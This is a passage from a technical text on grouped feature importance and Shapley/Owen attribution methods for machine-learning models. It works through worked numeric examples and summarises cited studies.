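The opposite complaint is that redrawing and refitting understate the importance of correlated variables. If a linear model gives a variable the weight $\beta$, and that variable has correlation $\rho$ with just one other variable, redrawing it increases the loss by $2\beta^2(1-\rho^2)$. This increase goes to zero as the correlation approaches 1, however large the weight. In the example, an independent variable with a weight of 0.44 would outrank both $x_1$ and $x_2$. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, consider this problem as serious as extrapolation. They argue that raising $x_1$ by one unit changes the output by the same amount at any correlation, and that somebody may later control the two variables separately.

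Their alternative never moves a variable far from its real value:

1. Divide the variable's range into intervals with equal numbers of cases.
2. For each case, move the variable from the bottom to the top of its interval, leave the other variables alone, and record the change in the output.
3. Join these changes end to end, one from each interval, to form curves across the whole range. The preferred version joins cases that are similar on the other variables.
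4. Take the variance of the curves as the variable's importance.

In the example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ each score 1.00 at any correlation. If a variable has no interactions, all its curves are identical. Averaging the changes within each interval before joining them gives the variable's main effect, so a total score well above the main effect indicates interaction. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, "working day" had a main effect of 0.09 and a total score of 0.56, in units of log rentals. Its strongest interaction was with the hour of day, because the morning and evening peaks disappear on days off.

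Zhu and Apley compared accumulated effects with shuffling on 10,000 simulated cases. By construction, $x_1$ and $x_2$ interacted and were equally important, while $x_3$, which had a correlation of 0.9 with $x_2$, was less important. In a random forest, shuffling gave them scores of 2.29, 1.87 and 2.01, so $x_3$ wrongly ranked above $x_2$. Accumulated effects gave 1.69, 1.65 and 1.24. Both methods ranked the variables correctly in a neural network that fitted the data as well as the forest did, which suggests that the forest's extrapolation caused the error. Accumulated effects took at most about three seconds per variable, compared with 10 to 60 seconds for 50 rounds of shuffling.

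Borgonovo and colleagues tried two other scores based on accumulated local effects. One squares each small step before adding it up, so its value depends on the width of the intervals, and its results were far from the conditional importance that they took as correct. The other gave the correlated $x_1$ and $x_2$ the same importance as three independent variables with the same weights. That result also differs from the conditional importance, but it is correct by Zhu and Apley's criterion. More simulations can't settle which criterion is better, because Zhu and Apley's concerns the effect of changing a correlated variable, while conditional importance measures the information that only that variable supplies.

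Neither answer gives the importance of $x_1$ and $x_2$ as a pair. The accumulated-effects scores add up to 2.00, although the pair accounts for 3.80 of the variance. Putting the two variables in one group removes most of the disagreement. If a group is independent of all the other variables, any realistic values for the group fit any values of the rest, so shuffling creates no impossible inputs and gives the group the same score as redrawing.

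### Four ways to score a group

Groups are seldom fully independent, so the choice of method still matters. Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2022), in *Grouped feature importance and combined features effect plot*, compare shuffling and refitting for whole groups. For each, they measure what the model loses without the group and what the group achieves by itself:

- **Shuffle the group**, and compare the error with that of the intact data.
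- **Shuffle everything except the group**, and compare the error with that of fully shuffled data.
- **Refit without the group**, and compare the error with that of the full model.
- **Refit with only the group**, and compare the error with that of always guessing the average.

They tested these measures on 1,000 simulated cases with three groups of ten variables. Groups A and B were near-copies of each other, and both reflected a hidden quantity $U$. Group C reflected an independent quantity $V$. The outcome was $2U + V$ plus a little noise. The model was a support vector machine, which can fit curves.

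| Group | Shuffle the group | Shuffle everything else | Refit without it | Refit with only it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.64 | 6.04 | −0.01 | 3.93 |
| B | 2.57 | 5.90 | 0.00 | 3.93 |
| C | 1.75 | 1.76 | 1.01 | 0.58 |

$U$ accounts for four times as much of the outcome's variance as $V$, but A and B can each replace the other, so refitting without each group in turn makes C look like the only one that matters. The last column shows how much A or B can do alone. Au and colleagues therefore recommend reading the two refitting scores together.

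The shuffling scores for A and B look more sensible but have a milder form of the same weakness. If the model splits the weight of $U$ evenly between A and B, shuffling one leaves half of the signal intact and should give a score of about 2, while shuffling both together should give about 8. Grouping solves the problem of shared information only when the variables that share it are in the same group, but here they are in different groups.

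Au and colleagues also propose building a set of groups by adding the most useful one at each step. Over 100 random divisions of the data, this procedure picked A first 46 times and B first 54 times. It always added C second, which reduced the squared error from 1.2 to 0.2. It added the remaining group in only 15 runs, even though the threshold for adding one was very low. These results show more clearly than any single column of the table that the model requires C and either A or B.

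The same pattern appeared in a real dataset, where a random forest predicted the heat value of 129 fuel samples from humidity, an ultraviolet-visible spectrum and a near-infrared spectrum. The ultraviolet-visible spectrum alone reduced the squared error by 15.7 compared with guessing the average. But when the near-infrared spectrum was available, the forest did slightly better without the ultraviolet-visible one.

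Removing whole groups does not correct a model that has learned the wrong weights. In another simulation by Au and colleagues, three groups had the same effect on the outcome but differed in how strongly their members were correlated. With a random forest, shuffling gave the least correlated group less than half the importance of the most correlated one. The forest's first splits used members of the most correlated group far more often, including members with no effect. *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (2026) tries to remove this kind of influence by grouping variables by their correlation given the outcome, which for a classifier means correlation within each class.

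Dividing a score by the size of the group can also mislead. Au and colleagues simulated a group of six variables, two of them useful, and a group of two variables, one of them useful. All three useful variables had equal effects, so the larger group should score twice as high, and it did, with about 1.1 against 0.55. Dividing by group size gives 0.18 and 0.27, which reverses the order because the larger group has a larger share of useless variables. A score per variable makes sense for someone who pays for each measurement, but it does not show which group the predictions depend on more.

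### Testing whether a group matters at all

A group that contributes nothing will still get a score slightly above or below zero by chance. Chamma, Thirion and Engemann (2023), in *Variable Importance in High-Dimensional Settings Requires Grouping*, combine conditional replacement with a significance test. They train a model on one part of the data and test it on the rest. They use a random forest to predict the group's variables from all the others, then shuffle the residuals, keeping those of the group's members together. For each test case, they record how much the error grows. The average increase divided by its standard error gives a $z$ score.

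If the group adds no information beyond the other variables, $z$ approximately follows a standard normal distribution in large samples, so a threshold of p < 0.05 should flag a useless group 5 percent of the time. The proof requires the model to approach the best possible one quickly enough as the data grow. It also requires the replacement values to come from the right distribution, which a random forest only approximates.

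The simulation had 1,000 cases and ten groups of five variables, with a correlation of 0.8 within each group. One variable in each of the first five groups affected the outcome. Chamma and colleagues varied the correlation between groups from 0 to 0.8 and repeated each setting 100 times. With a neural network, conditional replacement kept the false positive rate at the intended 5 percent throughout. Ordinary shuffling of whole groups ranked the groups about as well, but it flagged too many that had no effect when the correlation between groups was high. With a random forest, conditional replacement had a false positive rate closer to 5 percent than ordinary shuffling did, but the rate still exceeded 5 percent at strong correlations. The forest explained about 80 percent of the variance, compared with 95 percent for the network.

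So shuffling can rank groups well enough but still be unreliable for deciding which ones matter. Shapley-based group scores ranked groups less accurately. Their probability of placing a relevant group above an irrelevant one fell from about 0.95 at low correlations to 0.76 at high ones.

The calculation is slow for large groups, so Chamma and colleagues added a layer to the network that compresses each group into a short linear summary, and calculated importance from these summaries. With 1,000 variables in ten groups, this halved the computing time and identified the relevant groups about as well as before.

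They also predicted the ages of 8,357 participants in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, from 16 groups of variables. The groups ranged from a single demographic variable to 1,485 measures of brain connectivity. All but one of the 11 groups of brain measurements were significant at p < 0.001. Lifestyle and education were also significant at that level, so they carried information about age that the brain scans lacked. A model without the non-significant groups predicted about as well as the full one, with an average error of 2.9 years. This supports leaving those groups out, but it can't confirm the false-positive rate on real data, because nobody knows which groups are truly relevant.

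A significant result applies to the group as a whole. *Hierarchical Variable Importance with Statistical Control for Medical Data-Based Prediction* (2025) points out that grouping makes a real effect easier to detect but limits the error guarantee to the group. One relevant variable among 48 is enough to make a group significant, and the test does not identify that variable. Chamma and colleagues add that predefined groups help little if the important variables are scattered across all of them.

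### Adding up contributions in additive models

Additive models allow a much cheaper measure, because each variable's contribution is already separate. Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025), in *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups*, add the contributions of a group's members in each case, take the absolute value, and average over the $n$ training cases:

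$$I_G = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big| \sum_{j \in G} f_j(x_{ij}) \Big|$$

Here $f_j$ is the curve for variable $j$, shifted so that its average is zero. In a classifier, the curves are usually in log-odds. Computing the score requires no shuffling or retraining, and the analyst can define the groups after training and let them overlap. Adding a useless variable to a group hardly changes the score, because that variable's curve is nearly flat.

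A group's score cannot exceed the sum of its members' scores, and the gap between them shows how much the members' contributions cancel. For example, if $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.9 and the model is $x_1 + x_2$, each variable scores 0.80 and the pair scores 1.56, close to the sum. If the model is $x_1 - x_2$, each variable still scores 0.80, but the pair scores only 0.36.

Bosschieter and colleagues checked this behavior on a million simulated cases with two variables. When one variable was an exact copy of the other, the model split the signal evenly between them, so the pair's score was twice as high as either one's. When the variables were independent and had opposite effects, the pair scored slightly higher than one variable alone. When they had opposite effects and were highly correlated, the pair scored lower than either.

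The last result complicates the use of percentages. Bosschieter and colleagues suggest dividing a group's score by the score for all variables together, as statisticians do with explained variance. But in the model $x_1 - x_2$, the variable $x_1$ would account for 224 percent of the total. The percentages for different groups also need not add up to 100.

Unlike the removal methods, this formula measures how much a group moves the model's output, whether or not the movement improves predictions. If the model has fitted noise in a group of variables, the group will score high on $I_G$, even though shuffling it in new data would reduce accuracy little or not at all. The formula also covers only curves for single variables. Explainable boosting machines, the additive models used in the study, can learn terms for pairs of variables as well, and the analyst has to decide where to count a pair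 that spans two groups.

### Transforming the variables first

Disentangled feature importance, a method from Du and colleagues, converts the original variables into an equal number of independent ones, which avoids the choice between shuffling and redrawing. It measures the importance of each independent variable, then passes the scores back to the original variables according to how strongly each original variable responds to each independent one.

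With normally distributed variables and a linear model, the calculation is short. Let $\Sigma$ be the correlation matrix, $\Sigma^{1/2}$ its symmetric square root, and $\beta$ the vector of weights. The independent variable $j$ scores $c_j^2$, where $c_j$ is the $j$-th entry of $\Sigma^{1/2}\beta$, and the original variable $l$ receives

$$v_l = \sum_j \big(\Sigma^{1/2}\big)_{jl}^2 \, c_j^2$$

For $y = x_1 + x_2$ with a correlation of 0.9, $\Sigma^{1/2}$ has 0.847 on the diagonal and 0.531 off it. Both entries of $\Sigma^{1/2}\beta$ are then 1.378, so each independent variable scores 1.90, as does each original variable. The scores sum to 3.80, which equals the increase in error when the model is refitted without the pair. For $y = x_1 - x_2$, each variable scores 0.10, and the sum, 0.20, again equals the increase in error from refitting without the pair. In this linear setting, the importance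 of a group that is independent of all other variables is the sum of its members' scores, a property none of the removal methods has.

The drawback is that a variable can get credit even if the model doesn't use it. If $y = x_1$, $x_2$ has a weight of zero, and the two variables have a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives $x_1$ a score of 0.60 and $x_2$ a score of 0.40. Zhu and Apley reject conditional Shapley scores for the same behavior. Du and colleagues accept it because they want to show which measurements carry the predictive signal, and $x_2$ carries most of it at this correlation.

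The scores also depend on the conversion. The symmetric square root treats both variables alike, but we could also make them independent by keeping $x_1$ unchanged and reducing $x_2$ to the part that $x_1$ can't predict. For $y = x_1 + x_2$, the two independent variables would then score 3.61 and 0.19 instead of 1.90 each. Du and colleagues note this dependence. For deciding which variables to collect, they instead recommend measuring how much the prediction error rises when the model is refitted without a variable.

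## Dividing one decision among groups and then among their members

To explain a single decision, an analyst can divide the evidence among the groups first and then divide each group's share among its members. Shapley values can serve for both steps:

1. Fix the groups, and choose marginal or conditional replacement for the missing variables.
2. Treat each group as one player whose members all join at once, and compute the groups' Shapley values.
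3. Divide each group's share among its members with the Owen value, which averages a variable's added contribution over only those orders in which the members of each group join one after another.

### A game with 12 units of evidence

Suppose a classifier's score is $x_2(1 + x_3)$, where $x_2$ and $x_3$ are independent and each have mean zero. The data also contain $x_1$, an exact copy of $x_2$ that the formula doesn't use. The average score is 0. One case has $x_1 = x_2 = 6$ and $x_3 = 1$, so its score is 12.

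With conditional replacement, knowing either copy reveals that $x_2$ is 6. The expected score is then 6, because $x_3$ is still unknown and averages zero. Knowing only $x_3$ leaves the expected score at 0, and knowing $x_3$ and at least one copy gives 12. The three variables can join in six orders:

| Order of joining | Added by variables 1 and 2 together | Added by variable 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 6 |
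| 2, 1, 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 12 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 12 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 6 | 6 |

Plain Shapley values average over all six orders. Variable 3 gets 24/6 = 4, and variables 1 and 2, which are copies of each other, together get 48/6 = 8, or 4 each. If the copies form a group, variable 3 can't join between them, so the last two orders drop out. Averaged over the remaining four orders, the pair gets 36/4 = 9 and variable 3 gets 12/4 = 3. The copies are interchangeable, so they split the 9 equally, and each has an Owen value of 4.5.

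The pair's plain Shapley values add up to 8 instead of 9 because variable 3 adds value more often when the copies join separately. It adds 6 if either copy is already present and nothing otherwise. At least one copy comes before variable 3 two-thirds of the time when all three variables join separately in random order, but only half the time when the pair joins as a unit.

The plain Shapley value of $x_3$ rises with the number of copies, $n$, and equals $6n/(n+1)$, which is 3 for a single copy, 4 for two and 5.4 for nine. The pair's right share is 9 if the second copy is an accident of record-keeping, because deleting $x_1$ from the data would give $x_2$ a share of 9 and $x_3$ a share of 3. The right share is 8 if the three variables are separate parties, each of which could be present or absent without the others. If three companies supplied these variables and the classifier's owner wanted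 to pay them by contribution, the two that sell the same data would get 4 each, or 9 between them if they merged.

### The Owen value

Guillermo Owen introduced his value in 1977 for games in which some players have agreed in advance to act together. Suppose there are $m$ groups, and variable $i$ belongs to group $G$, which has $g$ members. The Owen value of $i$ is

$$\psi_i = \sum_{R} \sum_{T} \frac{r!\,(m-r-1)!}{m!} \cdot \frac{t!\,(g-t-1)!}{g!} \,\big[v(Q_R \cup T \cup \{i\}) - v(Q_R \cup T)\big]$$

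Here $R$ runs over all sets of other groups, $Q_R$ contains all the variables in those groups, and $T$ runs over all sets of other members of $G$. The numbers $r$ and $t$ are the sizes of $R$ and $T$. The first fraction is the probability that exactly the groups in $R$ come before $G$ when the groups join in random order. The second is the probability that exactly the members in $T$ come before $i$ within $G$.

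The Owen value can also be computed in two steps. For any subset $T$ of the group $G$, let $w(T)$ be the Shapley value that $G$ would get if its only members were those in $T$. The Owen value of $i$ is then its ordinary Shapley value in the game $w$ among the members of $G$.

In the example, the group's share would be $\tfrac{1}{2}(6) + \tfrac{1}{2}(12) = 9$ if the group contained only variable 1. It would also be 9 with only variable 2 or with both variables. Variable 1 therefore adds 9 to the group's share if it joins first and 0 if it joins last, for an average of 4.5.

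The two-step form also shows why the members' shares sum to the group's share. Shapley values always sum to the total of the game, and the total of $w$ is $w(G)$, the Shapley value of the complete group. The members' plain Shapley values need not sum to the group's, hence the difference between the 8 and the 9.

Dividing a group's total among its members can bring back a misreading that the total avoided. In the earlier suppressor example, the pair's total of 1.11 avoided the misreading, but the Owen values of its two members are again +5.56 and −4.44. This is because the score is a sum, so with marginal replacement each variable adds the same amount in every order.

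Miroshnikov and colleagues also consider another way to divide a group's share, the two-step Shapley value. It first gives each member its Shapley value in a game without the other groups, then divides the rest of the group's share equally among the members. The two copies again get 4.5 each, which is 3 from the game without variable 3 plus half of the remaining 3. If the group also contained a variable that never affected the score, the Owen value would give that variable nothing, while the two-step Shapley value would give it 1 and each copy 4. The two-step Shapley value does, however, require fewer calculations.

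### Sub-groups

The same method works for groups within groups. It divides each group's share among its sub-groups, then each sub-group's share among its members. At every level, the parts sum to the share being divided.

Suppose a fourth variable always adds 5 units to the 12-unit game, and the top-level groups are {1, 2, 3} and {4}, which get 12 and 5. If the first group has no sub-groups, its members get 4 each. If variables 1 and 2 form a sub-group, the sub-group gets 9 and variable 3 gets 3. The sub-group changes how the first group's 12 units are divided, but not the total.

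### The number of sets to evaluate

An exact calculation needs the value of $v$ for every set of variables that can occur while the players are joining. Plain Shapley values need all $2^k$ sets of $k$ variables. For the Owen value, at most one group can be partly present at any time. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, give the resulting limit for $m$ groups of sizes $k_1, \dots, k_m$:

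$$2^m + 2^{m-1}\sum_{g=1}^{m}\big(2^{k_g} - 2\big)$$

The first term counts the sets made up of whole groups. The second counts the sets with one incomplete group, which can occur with any combination of the other groups. Here are the numbers for 20 variables in four groups of five:

| Calculation | Sets to evaluate |
|---|---|
| Plain Shapley values | 1,048,576 |
| Owen values | 16 + 8 × 4 × 30 = 976 |
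| Two-step Shapley values | 16 + 4 × 30 = 136 |
| Group totals only | 16 |

These are counts of sets, not model evaluations. The value of one set is usually an average over many replacement values, so 976 sets with 500 replacements each would require 488,000 evaluations.

The saving depends on having groups of similar size. If one group has 17 variables and the other three have one each, the formula gives 16 + 8 × 131,070 = 1,048,576, which is no saving.

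### SHAP's partition method

The partition method in SHAP applies the idea of sub-groups to a whole tree of variables, such as one from hierarchical clustering. In a binary tree, every cluster splits into two parts. The method calculates how much each part adds when the other is absent and when it is present, averages the two amounts, and repeats the process inside each part.

When the tree is balanced, this takes far fewer evaluations than considering all sets. Each split above a cluster leaves a neighboring cluster that can be present or absent, so a cluster with $d$ splits above it has to be evaluated in $2^d$ situations. A balanced tree has $2^d$ clusters at that depth, which makes $4^d$ combinations of cluster and situation. With $n$ variables, the bottom level is $\log_2 n$ splits down, so the total grows in proportion to $n^2$. For 16 variables, a balanced tree requires 172 sets instead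 of 65,536, while a tree that splits off one variable at a time still requires all 65,536.

Even a quadratic number of sets is too many for images. A balanced tree over the pixels of a 256 × 256 image would need about 2.9 billion. The method therefore works from the top of the tree down and can stop early. According to SHAP's documentation page *Partition explainer*, stopping early often leaves credit on undivided clusters. That is acceptable for a patch of an image or a phrase in a text, where the cluster means something by itself. It can be misleading in a table of separate measurements, because the variables in an undivided cluster share its credit even if only one of them matters.

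For tabular data, the page recommends SHAP's permutation method, which can use the same tree without leaving credit assigned to whole clusters. With no limit on model evaluations, the partition, permutation and exact methods all give the same result. An analyst using the partition method on tabular data should therefore raise the limit until the attributions stop changing.

### Why grouping makes marginal attributions more stable

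Marginal replacement can give very different attributions for models that make the same predictions. In the 12-unit game, the score could be $x_1(1 + x_3)$ instead of $x_2(1 + x_3)$, and no real case would get a different score because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal. The attributions do differ:

| | Variable 1 | Variable 2 | Variable 3 | Group {1, 2} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal replacement, score uses $x_2$ | 0 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
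| Marginal replacement, score uses $x_1$ | 9 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Conditional replacement, either score | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 9 |

The figures for single variables are Owen values. They depend on the formula and the kind of replacement, but the pair always gets 9.

Miroshnikov and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the groups are independent of one another, every set of whole groups has the same value under marginal and conditional replacement, so each group's Shapley value is also the same under both.

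Conditional attributions are stable because they can't differ much between models that make similar predictions. For group Shapley values, the root-mean-square difference in a group's attribution between two models, taken over real cases, is at most the root-mean-square difference in their predictions. Marginal attributions to single variables have no such limit, because two models can agree on all realistic inputs and disagree on the unrealistic ones that marginal replacement creates.

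The theorem has three important limits:

- **The groups must be independent of one another.** If they are only weakly dependent, the two kinds of replacement give similar results but not identical ones.
- **The group totals must come from a game in which the groups are the players**, or from Owen values, which sum to the same totals. Sums of plain Shapley values can still disagree. In the example, conditional replacement gives the pair a plain total of 8, while marginal replacement gives it 9.
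- **The guarantee covers groups and not their members.** Members' shares are stable only if the members are independent of one another or the group has just one member. In the table, variable 1 gets anything from 0 to 9.

Miroshnikov and colleagues tested the effect of grouping on simulated data in which $X_1$ and $X_2$ were nearly identical, $X_3$ was independent, and the outcome was $3X_2X_3$ plus a little noise. They trained two gradient-boosting models on the same 25,000 cases. The models' predictions typically differed by 0.09, but their marginal attributions differed by 0.18 for $X_1$ and 0.19 for $X_2$. When $X_1$ and $X_2$ were treated as one player, the attributions to the pair differed by only 0.05.

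In a second experiment, they trained five models on data with slightly different amounts of noise in the near-copies and compared each model with the true formula. The models' predictions differed from the formula's by 0.06 to 0.07. Their attributions to $X_1$ differed by 0.07 to 0.67, with the largest difference in the model trained without noise, where the near-copies were exact functions of the same hidden quantity. The attributions to the pair differed by less than 0.05 for all five models.

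The result was weaker on real data. Miroshnikov and colleagues trained two models to predict credit-card default from 20 variables, and used mutual information to divide the variables into 15, 12, 10 and 6 groups. Attributions to groups differed less between the models than attributions to single variables did. But the total difference for groups fell to about the size of the difference in predictions only with six groups, when dependence between the groups was weakest. An analyst may therefore need coarse groups to get a stable explanation. If every variable depends on the others, the only independent grouping is a single group that contains all the variables and is assigned all the evidence.

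Grouping variables can change how they rank. In the same data, the customer's credit limit ranked above each of six monthly bill amounts but below the six bills as a group.

### Group totals in practice

Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, propose reporting only the group totals, without dividing them among the members. They prove that a group's Shapley value equals the sum of its members' plain Shapley values if the groups are independent of one another and the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group.

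These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. With independent variables, plain Shapley values divide an interaction equally among the variables involved, while group Shapley values divide it equally among the groups involved. An interaction between two variables in different groups is split in half either way. If three variables interact and two of them are in the same group, plain Shapley values give that group two thirds of the interaction, while group Shapley values give it half.

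Jullum and colleagues compared the two totals in simulations with ten variables. For linear models, the totals diverged as the correlation between groups increased. Adding products of two variables from different groups made no difference when the variables were independent, as expected. But the totals also differed substantially in a model with curved interactions between pairs of independent variables, which is puzzling because those interactions should be split in half too. The simulation estimated each average from 1,000 random draws, so sampling error may partly explain the difference.

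Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, in *Efficient and simple prediction explanations with groupShapley*, apply the method to three classifiers, using conditional replacement.

The first model is a random forest that predicts whether a customer will make a car-insurance claim. Its 23 variables are grouped into personal information, track record and car information. One customer was a 60-year-old married doctor with a red sports car and three claims in the past five years. His personal information lowered the predicted probability of a claim, while his track record and, to a lesser extent, his car raised it.

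The second classifier distinguishes patients with inflammatory bowel disease from healthy people by the activity of their genes. Jullum and colleagues grouped the genes into published sets that reflect known biological processes. The trained model used only 45 genes, which belonged to 23 of these sets. Because 23 sets have more than 8 million possible combinations, Jullum and colleagues estimated the Shapley values from a sample of 5,000 combinations.

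The model was trained only to separate patients from healthy people, but some gene sets got different attributions in Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis, the two forms of the disease in the data. The largest difference was in a set related to inflammation, which earlier studies had also linked to Crohn's disease. This is weak evidence that the attributions are correct, because the comparison covered only 27 people and Jullum and colleagues looked for supporting studies after seeing the results.

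The third classifier is a neural network that predicts mortgage default from a year of daily account balances. Attributions to single days would be hard to interpret, so Jullum and colleagues grouped the days into the four quarters of the year. To replace a missing quarter, they took the same quarter from other customers and adjusted it to meet the known balances at both ends. For one simulated customer, the steady decline in the balance over the third and fourth quarters raised the predicted risk more than the sharp fluctuations in the first quarter did.

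The attributions in all three examples are easy to read and mostly plausible, but none of the examples has a known correct attribution to compare them with. The attributions divide predicted probabilities rather than log-odds, so the shares depend on that choice of scale.

Jullum and colleagues acknowledge that group totals hide the contributions of individual variables, but they consider this an advantage in most situations because it keeps the explanation simple. An analyst who cares about a few variables can keep each as its own player and group the rest.

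### Bank forecasts

Mei and Lin apply nested Shapley values to changes in a bank's forecast of credit losses. Two runs of a forecasting system may differ in their loan data, economic scenario, models, business assumptions and manual adjustments. Analysts often explain the change by switching one input at a time from its old value to its new one. The steps add up to the total change, but the amount attributed to each input depends on the order of the switches.

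The proposal treats the five kinds of input as the top-level groups. It then divides the share of the economic scenario, for example, among general economic conditions, the labor market, real estate and interest rates. Each set requires a complete run of the forecasting system, so an exact calculation may be possible with 976 sets but not with a million.

Grouping is also practical in this application because some mixtures of old and new inputs won't run, for instance when a new model needs data in a format that the old loan file lacks. Mei and Lin recommend treating such inputs as one player. Their paper describes the method but reports no results from real forecasts.

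Grouping is unnecessary when there are few players. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026), a companion paper by Mei and Lin, uses plain Shapley values to divide the gap between forecast and actual losses among three models, which requires only eight sets. The models predict how often borrowers default, how much the bank loses when they do, and how quickly borrowers repay early.

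### Events and their features in temporal graphs

A temporal graph is a network whose links have timestamps, such as a record of which students visited which course pages and when. *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (Sussek and Heindorf, 2026) explains neural networks that make predictions from such graphs. It treats each event (one link at one time) as a group whose members are the event's features, its timing, and the information that reaches it through the node where it starts.

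The two-step form of the Owen value allows an approximation. Sussek and Heindorf sample combinations of the other events and combinations of the chosen event's members, then run the model on every pairing to estimate how much the event would contribute with only some of its members. A regression on these results estimates each member's share. Attributing a prediction to events took about 1.8 seconds, but dividing one event's share among its members took about 50 seconds, so in the comparison with other methods they divided only the shares of the three highest-ranked events.

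Sussek and Heindorf compared their two explainers with two earlier ones by keeping only the highest-ranked parts of the input and measuring how well this preserved the model's output. Across all datasets and measures, the version that divides events had an average rank of 1.58 out of 4, and the version that stops at events had 2.19. The earlier methods had 2.92 and 3.31. The comparison was not entirely equal, because one earlier method considered only 20 randomly chosen events per case and Sussek and Heindorf had to reconstruct part of the other's code.

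A more convincing result came from an artificial task in which a network had to predict the current time. The network received only the time differences between events, which were always 1, so it should not have been able to tell the time, yet it predicted it accurately. The attribution to events pointed to one link, between nodes H and B. Dividing that link's share showed that most of it belonged to the information arriving through H, even though H had no other events.

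Sussek and Heindorf then confirmed the fault by finding its cause in the network's code. When a node had no earlier events, the software inserted placeholder events at time zero, and the time difference from zero revealed the current time. They had located the problem from the link's total and identified the fault from how that total was divided within the link.

### When the grouping changes the shares

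The main objection to Owen values is that they depend on a grouping that somebody chose. Mei and Lin stress that the Owen value is a different rule for dividing the total and not a faster way to calculate plain Shapley values. The 12-unit game shows how much the choice can matter:

| Groups | Variable 1 | Variable 2 | Variable 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| {1, 2} and {3} | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
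| {1, 3} and {2} | 4.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| {2, 3} and {1} | 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Any of the three variables can rank last. The third and fourth rows give different shares to variables 1 and 2, which are exact copies, because only one of them is grouped with variable 3. All four rows sum to 12, so checking the total can't reveal a bad grouping.

Leaving the variables ungrouped is also a choice of grouping, because the plain Shapley values depend on how many copies of $x_2$ the data happen to contain. The players should correspond to things the reader wants to compare. Two copies of one measurement usually don't, which favors the second row. Grouping variable 3 with only one of the copies would be hard to justify.

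Jullum and colleagues say there is no gold standard for grouping, which is another reason to compare several groupings. If each variable adds the same amount in every order, all groupings give the same shares. Large differences between groupings therefore mean the shares depend on how the rule divides overlap and interaction.

An analyst can report the least and the most that each group adds, depending on which other groups are already present. Calculating the group totals already produces these numbers. In the 12-unit game, the pair adds between 6 and 12 and variable 3 adds between 0 and 6, so their shares of 9 and 3 are the midpoints of wide ranges.

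## Classifiers whose evidence adds up exactly

The simplest built-in decompositions come from classifiers that compute the log-odds as a sum with one term per variable. A group's total is the sum of its members' terms. However, there is usually more than one exact way to divide the log-odds among the variables, and a variable can count for a class under one division and against it under another.

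### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier, such as logistic regression, multiplies each variable by a weight and adds a constant:

$$\text{log-odds} = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_kx_k$$

When a classifier's score is a weighted sum, variable $j$ contributes $w_jx_j$. The same division works for a classifier that scores each class by the dot product of the case with a stored prototype, because the difference between two such scores is also a weighted sum.

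The size of a term depends on where the variable's scale starts. Suppose the log-odds of flu are 1.2 times the patient's temperature in degrees Celsius, minus 45.4. At 39 °C the log-odds are 1.4, with 46.8 from temperature and −45.4 from the constant. If we measure from a normal temperature of 37 °C instead, temperature contributes 2.4 and the constant is −1.0. Both versions are exact, but the second is much easier to interpret. A common choice is to measure each variable from its average in the data, which makes its term equal to its Shapley value with marginal replacement.

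In the earlier suppressor example, the log-odds are $5.56x_1 - 4.44x_2$, and both variables average zero. For a case with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, $x_1$ contributes +5.56 and $x_2$ contributes −2.22, for a total of 3.33 when calculated from the unrounded weights. By this division, $x_2$ is evidence against the first class.

### The chain rule for evidence

Weight of evidence leads to a different exact division. For groups $G_1, \dots, G_m$, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues use the chain rule of probability to write the evidence for class $h$ against class $h'$ as

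$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \frac{P(x_{G_i} \mid x_{G_1}, \dots, x_{G_{i-1}}, h)}{P(x_{G_i} \mid x_{G_1}, \dots, x_{G_{i-1}}, h')}$$

Each term measures how much better $h$ predicts a group's values than $h'$ does, given the groups already counted. The terms add up to the total for any grouping and any order, but the individual terms can change with the order.

For the same case, with each variable as its own group, there are two orders:

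1. **$x_1$ first.** Alone, $x_1 = 1$ supplies $2x_1 = 2.00$. In the first class, this value is exactly average, so we would expect $x_2$ to be 0. In the second class, it is 2 above average, so we would expect $x_2$ to be 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The actual value, 0.5, is closer to 0 than to 1.6, so it supports the first class. The leftover variance is 0.36, so $x_2$ adds $(1.1^2 - 0.5^2)/(2 \times 0.36) = 1.33$.
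2. **$x_2$ first.** Alone, $x_2$ supplies nothing, because its distribution is the same in both classes. Then $x_1$ adds the full 3.33.

Averaging over the two orders gives +2.67 for $x_1$ and +0.67 for $x_2$. The total is still 3.33, but $x_2$ now counts in favor of the first class.

Both signs are correct because the two methods make different comparisons. The weights compare $x_2 = 0.5$ with $x_2 = 0$, which would have supported the first class more strongly. The chain rule compares knowing that $x_2$ is 0.5 with not knowing $x_2$. Given $x_1 = 1$, learning $x_2$ favors the first class whenever $x_2$ is below 0.8, the midpoint between the two expected values.

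The order of the groups does not matter when they are independent of each other within each class. If we add the third variable from the earlier example, $x_3$, with a value of 0.5, it contributes 1.00 and the pair contributes 3.33, whichever comes first.

Most classifiers don't calculate the probabilities that the chain rule requires. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues therefore fit a second model to the classifier's predictions, which makes the method a post-hoc explanation. If the independence structure is known, they suggest applying the chain rule in an order that makes the probabilities simple. Otherwise, they suggest using a random order or sorting by the size of the evidence. When there are many classes, their method rules out some at each stage. For example, it might first give the evidence for viral over bacterial diseases, and then for flu over the other viral diseases.

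Their accuracy test used a classifier and a second model that both assumed independent variables, so it reveals little about coupled ones. They also interviewed ten machine-learning practitioners who used the method to explain a news-article classifier with 59 variables. The practitioners had no strong overall preference between groups and single variables. Two of them gave wrong answers because they confused negative evidence with a negative value of the variable, a mistake that clear labels might prevent.

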